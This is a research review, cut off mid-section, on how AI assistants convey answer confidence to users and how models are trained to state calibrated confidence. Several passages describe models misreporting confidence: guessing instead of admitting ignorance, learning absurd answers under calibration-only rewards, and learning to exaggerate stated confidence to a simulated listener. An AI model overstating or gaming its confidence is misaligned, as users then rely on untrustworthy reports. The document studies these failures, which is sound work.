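In a UC Irvine news release (2025), Steyvers calls the first difference between models and users the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap. The calibration gap was large for the two older models and small for GPT-4o mini, while the discrimination gap was large for all three. People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's own probabilities contained much of the information they needed.

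The choice of questions may exaggerate the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence from low to high, so the set had more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a user who expected its normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose answers people misjudged the most. PaLM2 was right on 50% of the selected questions and 51% of the full test.

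### Longer answers and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations were long, short, or limited to the opening phrase and the answer. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers seem to have treated length itself as a sign of quality, though a model can write a fluent paragraph in support of a wrong answer. If an assistant explains its doubts at length, the length may therefore increase readers' trust in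 the answer and partly offset the doubts.

The opening phrases had a strong effect in the intended direction. Each participant saw all three, in an order unrelated to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that matches its wording to its confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" 65 to 75%, and "sure" anything higher. With matched wording, people's estimates came closer to the truth for all three models.

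The researchers chose those cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which overstates how well the method works. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.20, still lower than the 0.26 for ordinary explanations. A bigger limitation is that nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Over time, people might learn to rely on such wording more, or stop noticing it.

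In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording improved their beliefs but did not make these answers more accurate. Participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Most had no specialist knowledge to draw on.

### How well people know their own ability

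Whether to follow a doubtful answer also depends on how likely the user is to do better alone. Suppose a farmer and an assistant each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about crops, and the farmer gets 60 right and the assistant 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 46 questions and the assistant is right on 28 of those, so the farmer should follow the assistant. But a farmer who wrongly expects to get 80 right will overrule the assistant whenever they disagree, and will get 60 right instead of 70 despite understanding what "7 out of 10" means.

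This overconfidence is common. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Working alone, participants were right about two-thirds of the time. Almost 80% of them were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

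A randomly chosen group also saw an AI's estimate, as a percentage, for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was calibrated and was better than the average person but worse than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Seeing its estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, but 68% of those who saw them would have done better by simply following the AI.

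Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated about their own ability gained 1.4 points more. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people lost out mainly when the AI was right, while underconfident people lost out mainly when it was wrong.

The people with the most to gain from the AI also tended to be among the worst at judging their own ability. Caplin and colleagues measured inequality as the gap in predicted accuracy between people a quarter of the way from the top and people a quarter of the way from the bottom. The AI narrowed this gap from 5.8 to 3.9 points. They estimated that it would have narrowed to 2.3 points if everyone had known their own ability exactly.

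Numeracy might account for part of this result. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, and someone who sets it to 90 to mean "fairly sure" will look overconfident. The same person may also gain less from an AI's percentage because they struggle to use it, which is unrelated to self-knowledge. Adjusting for scores on a short test of abstract reasoning barely changed the result, but the researchers did not test numeracy.

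### What "85% confident" means to users

People may disagree about what a confidence figure describes. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a phone chat about a medicine's side effects, where the assistant marked its replies as "85%" or "30%" confident, or as "high" or "low" confidence.

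All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted confidence in different ways. Some took the percentage as the chance that the reply was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the source the reply cited. One thought a very confident assistant had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

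These differences in interpretation affect what people do next. In the earlier example about aphids, the assistant named a spray, a dose, a time of day and a waiting period. A farmer who takes "85% confident" as the chance that the whole answer is right has a reason to check it before spraying. One who thinks it means that 85% of the text is accurate may expect a small slip, perhaps in the time of day, and not worry about the dose. One who thinks the assistant has checked everything won't look at the label. Stating how many past answers were right would rule out most of these interpretations, though the interviewers did not try this.

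A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each interpretation is. Most participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some disagreed, pointing out that a percentage is still vague if nobody explains where it came from. Many also wanted sources they could inspect themselves.

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know that a chatbot was not confident, compared with 77% for legal advice and 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked answers. They were more likely to search online or look at the sources it gave. Perhaps few people think of asking, or they doubt that the reply would be worth much.

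Almost everyone in the survey checked some answers, but only 14 people said they always did. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate. The photograph and question-answering experiments suggest that many of them were overconfident.

### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues tested these displays on 5,151 American adults, again all regular AI users. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a chat. It showed a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. For example, the wrong answer about the plant was to water it every day.

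Some participants saw only the answer. Others saw one of five additions:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence, such as "Plant experts agree"

Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw a statement of confidence, those who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. The sample is large enough to be sure that there was an effect, probably between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but this is only about a sixth of the standard deviation in people's ratings. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the averages are about 69 and 66, though the conversion is rough because people rated how accurate the answer seemed, not the chance that it was right. The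 gap of 3 or 4 points is still much smaller than the 55 points between "85%" and "30%".

People on average rated an answer well above the middle of the scale even when it came with a statement of low confidence. They were also not good at spotting errors themselves, giving right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. A statement of confidence therefore shifted their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

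#### The format

The format made little difference. People rated accuracy slightly higher with source icons alone (3.79) than with a percentage or a bubble (both 3.66), but neither difference was statistically significant. They trusted the chatbot a little less with a percentage than with a label or source icons.

These averages don't show which format is best, because they combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions. A format that made people trust everything would score highest. A good format should raise ratings when the AI's confidence is high and lower them when it is low. The researchers found no significant difference between formats in how well they did this for perceived accuracy. So although people in the interviews preferred percentages, percentages did not produce a stronger response.

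#### Confident errors

After rating the chatbot, participants learned whether its answer was right and then rated the chatbot again. This feedback affected trust far more than any display did. Trust rose by about 0.5 points after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one, and the display format no longer had a detectable effect.

Errors reduce trust more when the AI has stated high confidence than when it has stated low confidence. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Part of this difference probably arises because people who start with more trust can lose more of it. The interviews suggest that disappointment also contributes. One participant said a confident mistake would make him very angry and that he would probably stop using AI. Another felt that a warning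 of low confidence would at least have prepared him.

#### One screenshot per person

Random assignment and a large sample make this good evidence about first impressions of a single answer, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that someone uses every week. A person who sees only "30%" may not know whether that is unusual for the chatbot. By the tenth answer, the same person might notice that most show a figure around 85% and treat the 30% as a warning. Steyvers and colleagues found much stronger effects when the same people read "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" on different questions. But they also put the phrases at the start of the answer and asked people directly for a probability, so the repeated comparisons may explain only part of the difference.

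The participants also did not have to make a decision, such as whether to water a plant or take a tablet, and they could not open a source or search the web. The results therefore do not show whether a display leads people to rely on answers appropriately. A small change in belief might not alter any decisions, or it might be enough to make someone given a doubtful answer about a medicine call a pharmacist. The study could not measure users' calibration either, which requires many judgements about answers at different levels of confidence.

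### When the stated confidence is wrong

Warren and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might do better to understate its confidence, since people punish confident errors. Another experiment shows a drawback of understating it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 126 people identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's choice and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

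After ten practice photographs, the researchers asked whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most thought the confidence was about right. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was calibrated, underconfident or overconfident, and showed them during practice which answers were right. The table covers the 30 photographs that followed.

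| Average confidence shown | Help given | Recognised that it was too low or too high | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |
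| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, people largely accepted the confidence figures as stated. Those who saw inflated confidence followed more wrong advice, and those who saw understated confidence rejected more good advice. Both errors lowered accuracy by about 5 points. An assistant that understates its confidence to protect its reputation could therefore leave users about as badly off as one that overstates it.

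The calibrated AI was the most useful even though its advice was no better. People working alone identified about 65% of these photographs correctly, so a gain of 12 points would take them to about 77%, higher than the AI's 70%. People and the AI apparently made different mistakes, and a calibrated confidence figure helped people decide when to switch to the AI's answer.

Explaining the problem made most participants aware that their AI's stated confidence was inaccurate, but did not help them correct for it. Those who knew that their AI was overconfident could have treated its 80% as 70%. Instead, they lost trust in its answers as well as its confidence figures. They followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. The explanation may have added to their distrust because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right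 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But people with the underconfident AI also trusted its answers less after learning about the problem, when they had good reason to trust them more.

Outside an experiment, users are unlikely to discover such an error. If an assistant states 80% confidence in ten answers and seven are right, this doesn't show that it is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated assistant would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. A user would need to learn the outcomes of roughly a hundred answers to detect a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy with reasonable certainty. People given the chatbot in rural Rwanda sent about 25 messages each in six months, and many of their questions had no outcome they could easily check. Developers can find the error much more easily because they can compare the stated confidence with a record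 of marked answers.

### Warnings and guidance

Most chatbots attach the same general warning to every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a warning with more detailed messages about using AI for health questions. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a chat. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a poor reply and explained what was wrong with it. Depending on the group, the risks were general or specific to health, and some people also read about how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

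On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 with the short warning and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, and adding an explanation of how models work had no clear further effect. The cards did not improve people's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health questions. That confidence averaged 3.97 with the short warning and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

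The cards' effect varied with AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two questions. Among people who saw only the short warning, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The published estimates imply that the cards lowered people's confidence about when to use the models by roughly 0.6 points among those who answered neither question correctly, and raised it by about 0.3 points among those who answered both correctly.

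Zhou and colleagues had not predicted any of the ten or more such interactions they tested, but this one remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. They treat higher confidence as a sign that a message has helped people decide, but lower confidence could be better for users who know little about AI. Caplin and colleagues found that people who overrate themselves make worse use of AI, and the least knowledgeable participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment began as the most confident. The experiment cannot establish who benefited because it measured how sure people felt, not whether they made good decisions.

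In their comments on the cards, many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. Like the fixed accuracy figure in the loan experiment, a general warning can't show users which answers are doubtful.

Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, tried to fill this gap with guidance on what people and the AI each do well. Showing the AI's uncertainty did not by itself improve the joint performance of people and AI, but the guidance helped. The likely reason is that when a person and an AI are both unsure, a figure only confirms the doubt, and the person needs some other basis for choosing between their own judgment and the AI's.

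An assistant might guide a farmer with yellowing beans by saying, "I know the common diseases, but you can see the leaves and I can't, so trust your eyes about which leaves turned yellow first." This tells the farmer which parts of the problem each of them can judge better, without requiring the farmer to understand a percentage. Developers would still have to test which parts their assistant handles well, and the results might differ between crops and languages.

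More detail about uncertainty is not always better, even for experts. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnostic advice with either no information about its uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. They conclude that a moderate amount best supports appropriate reliance. Both amounts improved people's understanding of the AI, but the larger amount did not make the AI seem more transparent.

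### Whether numeracy changes these effects

People with limited numeracy might respond less to "85%" because the figure means little to them. They might also respond more, if they have no other way to judge an answer and treat any number as a sign of expertise. It is hard to tell from the samples in these studies.

| Study | Participants | Information on numeracy or education |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 US adults | None on either |
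| Caplin and colleagues | 732 US adults | A test of abstract reasoning, but none of numeracy |
| Warren and colleagues, experiment | 5,151 US adults who use AI monthly | Education similar to that of US adults, but no test of numeracy |
| Li and colleagues | 252 online participants | No results by numeracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | 500 US adults | 275 with at least a bachelor's degree, at most 8 who had not finished high school, and no test of numeracy |
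| Jaki and colleagues | 101 health professionals and advanced medical students | Almost certainly few people with low numeracy |

The experiment by Warren and colleagues probably included the most people with low numeracy. Across the countries in the OECD's survey, a quarter of adults are at or below Level 1 in numeracy, which would be almost 1,300 people in a sample of this size. Regular AI users are probably more numerate, but even one in ten would be more than 500 people. The researchers recorded education, a rough substitute for numeracy, but did not report whether the displays worked differently for less educated participants. The average effect could therefore be small because some participants understood "30%" and others ignored it.

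Schäfer and colleagues found that numeracy did not explain their results, and the experiments on loans and heart disease described earlier did not find an effect of numeracy either. Numeracy may still matter. If a display of uncertainty improves nobody's decisions, it cannot help numerate people more than others. A study could also miss a real difference if even its least numerate participants could read a percentage, as most adults in rich countries probably can.

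AI literacy affected the results in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but their cards described risks in words and examples, so participants had no probabilities to interpret.

None of the studies shows what happens when a user cannot interpret the figure at all. Such a user could still judge the answer by its other features, including its length. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer answers made people more confident but no better at judging whether the answers were correct. A long, fluent answer marked "30%" could therefore convince a farmer with limited numeracy more than a short one marked "85%".

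## Training an assistant to choose its wording and format

Developers can train a model to adjust its tone, its length and the figure it states, and can have the assistant give that figure in the format a user understands best, but none of this helps if the figure is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports a test of misplaced hedges. When hedges appeared only on a partner's wrong contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. In another condition, where only 69% of the hedges fell on errors, a hedge on a correct contribution cut its acceptance from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors fell by only 16 points, which could have been due to chance.

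### Reading confidence from a model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The model can write "Confidence: 90%" after its answer, or it can judge the answer true or false, and the developer uses the probability it assigns to "true". In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues tested both methods on open models of the time. Both gave poorly calibrated estimates, and more accurate models were no better calibrated.

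An assistant may misstate its chance of being right partly because it repeats percentages that were common in the text it learned from. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in different kinds of text and found that 100% is especially common in newspaper articles, where people often say they are certain, while 50% is more common in books and Reddit comments. They also cite evidence that later training adds to overconfidence, because the software that stands in for human raters gives hedged statements lower scores.

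Developers can also ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. If seven of them agree, the confidence estimate is 70%. This takes ten times the computing, plus a comparison of the answers. The estimate also depends on the model's settings, because a model that always picks its most probable next word will give the same answer all ten times, even when it is wrong.

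The third source is the model's internal activity. Kapoor and colleagues collected answers marked right or wrong and trained a small network to predict the mark from the model's internal features. The predictions improved when training also adjusted the model slightly. About a thousand marked answers were enough to beat asking the model or sampling its answers. Models could also learn to judge other models' answers, so the estimate need not come from the model that wrote the reply. A developer who has already marked answers to build counts such as "7 out of 10 were right" could reuse them for this training.

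### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

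| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort (OpenAI) | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort (Anthropic) | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (Google) | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 4% |

These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't show what share of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 500 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives 177 wrong answers, about one in five of all its answers, and the second gives 20, or one in 26. Someone who can't check an answer may be better off with the second model, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

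### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who guesses a birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, which is better than leaving a blank. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

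Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, which is a slip), and the same model would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should admit ignorance.

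Training a model to follow such instructions has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt in which the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets, and presents a new training method meant to fix this. The assistant then decides whether to answer, with no separate rule for turning a confidence figure into a decision.

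A user who can't read percentages can easily understand "I don't know." But someone has to choose how confident the assistant must be before it answers, and a farmer who struggles with "75%" can't set that target. The right target also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong answer about a spray does little harm if the farmer will read the label anyway, but it could destroy the crop if the farmer won't. If the target is 75%, an assistant that only answers or abstains also gives the same plain reply at 76% confidence as at 99%.

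### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can instead learn to state a confidence figure with every answer. The usual training for models that reason step by step gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward. If the model states confidence q, the reward is

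1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is the same squared gap that measures communication error, except that q is now the confidence the model states rather than what a user believes. This term is zero when the model states its true confidence, leaving p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. So the model does best by giving that answer and stating its confidence honestly.

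Take an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average reward, right-or-wrong | Average reward with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training used the Brier score alone, the honest answer with 70% confidence would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0, the best possible score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration could teach models to do this. With both parts, the absurd answer still scores 0, but an honest answer scores higher on average unless it has no chance of being right.

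The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score rewards honesty too, but its penalties have no upper limit. When it is added to the right-or-wrong reward, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the absurd answer again scores higher.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

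| | Right answers, similar questions | Calibration error | Right answers, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as expected if it claimed near certainty for almost every answer. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. Using the Brier score fixed most of these problems with its confidence but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

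Some of the gain came from having the model write out its doubts before giving a figure. Without that step, the calibration error was 0.09, and the response was less than half as long. Asking the conventionally trained model to write out its doubts hardly reduced its error, which was still 0.34.

The results on other question sets are less reassuring, because a calibration error of 0.21 could lead an assistant to state 9 out of 10 when it is right 7 times out of 10. A farmer's question in Chichewa about beans is probably further from the training questions than American trivia is. Developers would still need to correct the figures using answers to users' questions, marked right or wrong.

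Two methods from autumn 2026 build on the same scoring rule. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses while it reasons. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) takes the confidence estimate from a trained readout of the model instead of from its text. A readout suits an assistant that adapts to its users because it produces the estimate before any wording is chosen, so software can present it as a percentage, a count or a phrase.

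### Training on what a listener believes

Those rewards depend only on the number the model states, but two methods from 2024 reward a model based on what a reader believes after reading its answer.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model combined them into one summary. If a claim appeared in 90% of the paragraphs, the summary stated it with about 90% confidence, in words or numbers. Training on these summaries taught the small model to write the same way.

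The second stage worked as follows:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Give the paragraph and the original question to a simulated reader, which lists the possible answers and assigns a probability to each.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

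If the reader assigns the right answer a 70% probability, the reward is −0.36. If the paragraph misleads the reader into assigning it only 10%, the reward is −2.3. A confident paragraph therefore raises the reward only when it is right. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated predictions from the trained model's text than from the text of models trained only to be accurate. The skill carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained on.

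In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on whether a listener accepts an answer. A "speaker" model gave ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Software removed the answer from each response, so that a "listener" model had to judge by how sure the response sounded. The listener accepted a response if it estimated the chance of the answer being right at above 0.66, the median for the training data. The researchers ranked right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted. The speaker learned from about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

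Five people then judged the answers as if a teammate in a trivia game had given them. On questions they didn't already know the answer to, they accepted 32 wrong answers before the training and 17 after it, out of almost 80 responses each time. They accepted 31 right answers before and 30 after. Five carefully screened annotators are too few to show how most people would respond, but the result shows that training with a simulated listener can help real listeners.

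LACIE also changes cues other than numbers. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right, which could help people for whom numbers mean little. Its new tone was not always welcome, though. When asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it added "Duh" after giving the month and claiming 100% confidence.

Later methods take more account of differences between readers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trains a model on people's average ratings to estimate how much confidence a hedged sentence conveys, and acknowledges that averaging hides how much people disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each phrase a distribution of probabilities. It builds these distributions from three language models' ratings, anchored to human scores, so the ratings may not vary in the same way that people's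 do.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained one version of a model to express its confidence in words and another to predict it as a number, and found neither much harder to learn. Percentages therefore have no great advantage in training. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and found that 61% of the methods used numbers. This popularity has more to do with convenience, since researchers can easily extract and score numbers.

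### When the simulated listener reads numbers too well

Band and colleagues justify their simulated reader by saying that reading "is not a fundamentally hard task", since a reader given a paragraph that lists the possible answers with percentages only has to copy them out. Software can do this, but many people can't. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's confidence statements are plain percentages, and suggest that future work could tailor the wording to particular groups of users.

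Training with a simulated listener that interprets every percentage correctly will favour percentages even when they confuse real users. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure, and half of its users read "90%" correctly while the other half take any percentage to mean "fifty-fifty". The communication error measured with the simulated listener is zero, but the average squared error across real users is half of 0.4², or 0.08. A phrase with an error of 0.02 would reduce that error by a factor of four, but training would steer the model away from it, and the developer would see the reward go up.

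Asking a language model to play a less skilled reader doesn't reliably solve this. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, compared simulated readers of science news with 30 science and engineering undergraduates. A model given only the questions to answer, with no persona, was far too accurate and never chose "I do not know". Its rate of correct answers differed from the students' by 61 percentage points on average, and by 60 when it was given a mixture of student personas. After several more changes, including having it answer from a short summary instead of the full text, the gap was still 33 points. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), 30% of people found one set of hospital discharge instructions difficult, while the model playing the patients predicted that nobody would.

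Panda (2026) suggests in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* that a model has few examples to learn from because people who can't read a bar chart seldom write about the experience. When told to make mistakes, the model may make tidy, logical ones, unlike the erratic mistakes of a confused person.

An imperfect simulation can still be useful. Soós and colleagues used simulated readers to select training articles, and real readers then learned 78% of what they had not known, compared with 72% from a strong alternative. But the simulated readers in that study compared articles of the same kind, so their excessive skill probably affected the results for all the articles similarly. A comparison between "70%" and "7 out of 10" depends directly on the reader's skill with numbers, so developers have to check simulated users against real ones before training on them.

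A different danger is that a simulated listener with poor numeracy can teach the model to exaggerate. Suppose the listener interprets every percentage as being halfway between its true value and 50%, so it takes "90%" to mean 70%. If the model's reward depends on what the listener believes, the model will learn to say "90%" when it is 70% sure. It would then exaggerate to all users, including those who read percentages correctly. Developers can prevent this by letting the model choose only among true statements. When it is 70% sure, it could choose between "likely", "70%" and "7 out of 10", but could not say "90%".

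### Choosing a format for each user

With that restriction, the choice of format becomes a well-defined problem. The assistant has a confidence p and a user u, and for each format f, the user will end up believing some probability q. The best format is the one with the smallest expected error:

choose the f that minimises the average of (q − p)², given p, f and u.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) explains that this is difficult because people with low numeracy often misread numbers, while people in general disagree about what words mean. The table below uses invented figures for an assistant that is 70% sure of its answer. Group A is comfortable with percentages and group B is not. The spread is a standard deviation, and the error is squared bias plus variance, as before.

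| Group | Format | Average belief | Spread | Communication error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Likely" | 67% | 13 points | 0.018 |
| A | "70%" | 70% | 5 points | **0.003** |
| A | "7 out of 10" | 72% | 7 points | 0.005 |
| B | "Likely" | 66% | 17 points | 0.031 |
| B | "70%" | 58% | 22 points | 0.063 |
| B | "7 out of 10" | 67% | 12 points | **0.015** |

The percentage is best for group A and the count is best for group B. Giving group A the count adds less than 0.003 to the error, while giving group B the percentage adds almost 0.05. If the assistant doesn't know which group a user belongs to, the count is therefore the better choice unless the chance that the user is in group B is below about 6%.

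Real figures could differ a lot from these. If group B found counts as confusing as percentages, there would be no reason to adapt the format to the user. If group A badly misread counts, it would be more important to identify the user correctly. The best format also changes with p, so the assistant would need a separate table of errors for small risks. It would also need one for each language.

A developer who has measured these errors can put them in a lookup table that software uses to choose the format, without retraining the model. Anyone can inspect and correct the table. A model trained on listeners' responses might learn subtler combinations of wording and tone, but it would be harder to find out why it gives one user a number and another a word.

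### Working out what a user needs

#### Guessing from the user's writing

An assistant that tried to infer numeracy from spelling, grammar or vocabulary would mostly be measuring literacy. Suppose it identified everyone with low literacy perfectly, gave them counts, and gave everyone else percentages. People who read well but struggle with numbers, about 5% of adults in the OECD's survey, would get a format they misunderstand. Given the errors in the table above, this would work slightly worse than giving everybody counts.

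Real guesses would be less accurate and could follow stereotypes. Panda warns that a language model may associate poor chart reading with signs of little education, although the two are only weakly related. An assistant could make the same mistake with numeracy. It might give a simplified answer to a trader who writes English as a third language and "70%" to a fluent writer who never understood percentages, without either of them knowing why.

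A model that guesses its user is an uneducated farmer might change its stated confidence in an answer as well as the format. When Ulmer and colleagues gave models different social roles, both the wording and the accuracy of the stated confidence varied. Keeping the confidence estimate separate from the wording would prevent the guess from affecting the estimate.

#### Asking the user

A test question is more direct, but it has to suit the people who answer it. *ReLay* (2026), a study of personalised health summaries, included one numeracy question in a survey of 128 people, and all of them answered it correctly, so it could not distinguish between levels of numeracy. The World Risk Poll's question about 10% and 1 out of 10 would do this much better in low-income countries.

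But some people will pass it by guessing. Suppose half of an assistant's users belong to group B and a third of those guess correctly. A quarter of those who pass would then still need the count, and a percentage is the better choice only when that share is below 6%. The assistant would have to ask several questions or use the practice question about how many of ten days will stay dry, which is harder to guess and also teaches the format.

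Another option is to match a model's hedges to each user's own reading of them, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* suggests. The assistant would have to ask users what chance "likely" stands for. People who struggle with numbers would find this hard to answer, except perhaps with something like the ten beans.

#### Letting the user switch

An assistant could start with one format and change it on request, for example when the user says "give me the percentage". It would not have to test users or make assumptions about them, and it could remember their choice. But people don't always know when they have misunderstood. Someone who thinks a 70% chance of rain means rain for 70% of the day has no reason to ask for another format. Others may choose a format they understand less well, as the British survey on birth choices suggested.

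These problems are smaller if the assistant starts with the count. The users who then have to ask for a different format are mostly those who want percentages, and they probably understand percentages. They lose little if they never ask.

#### Giving everyone a word and a count

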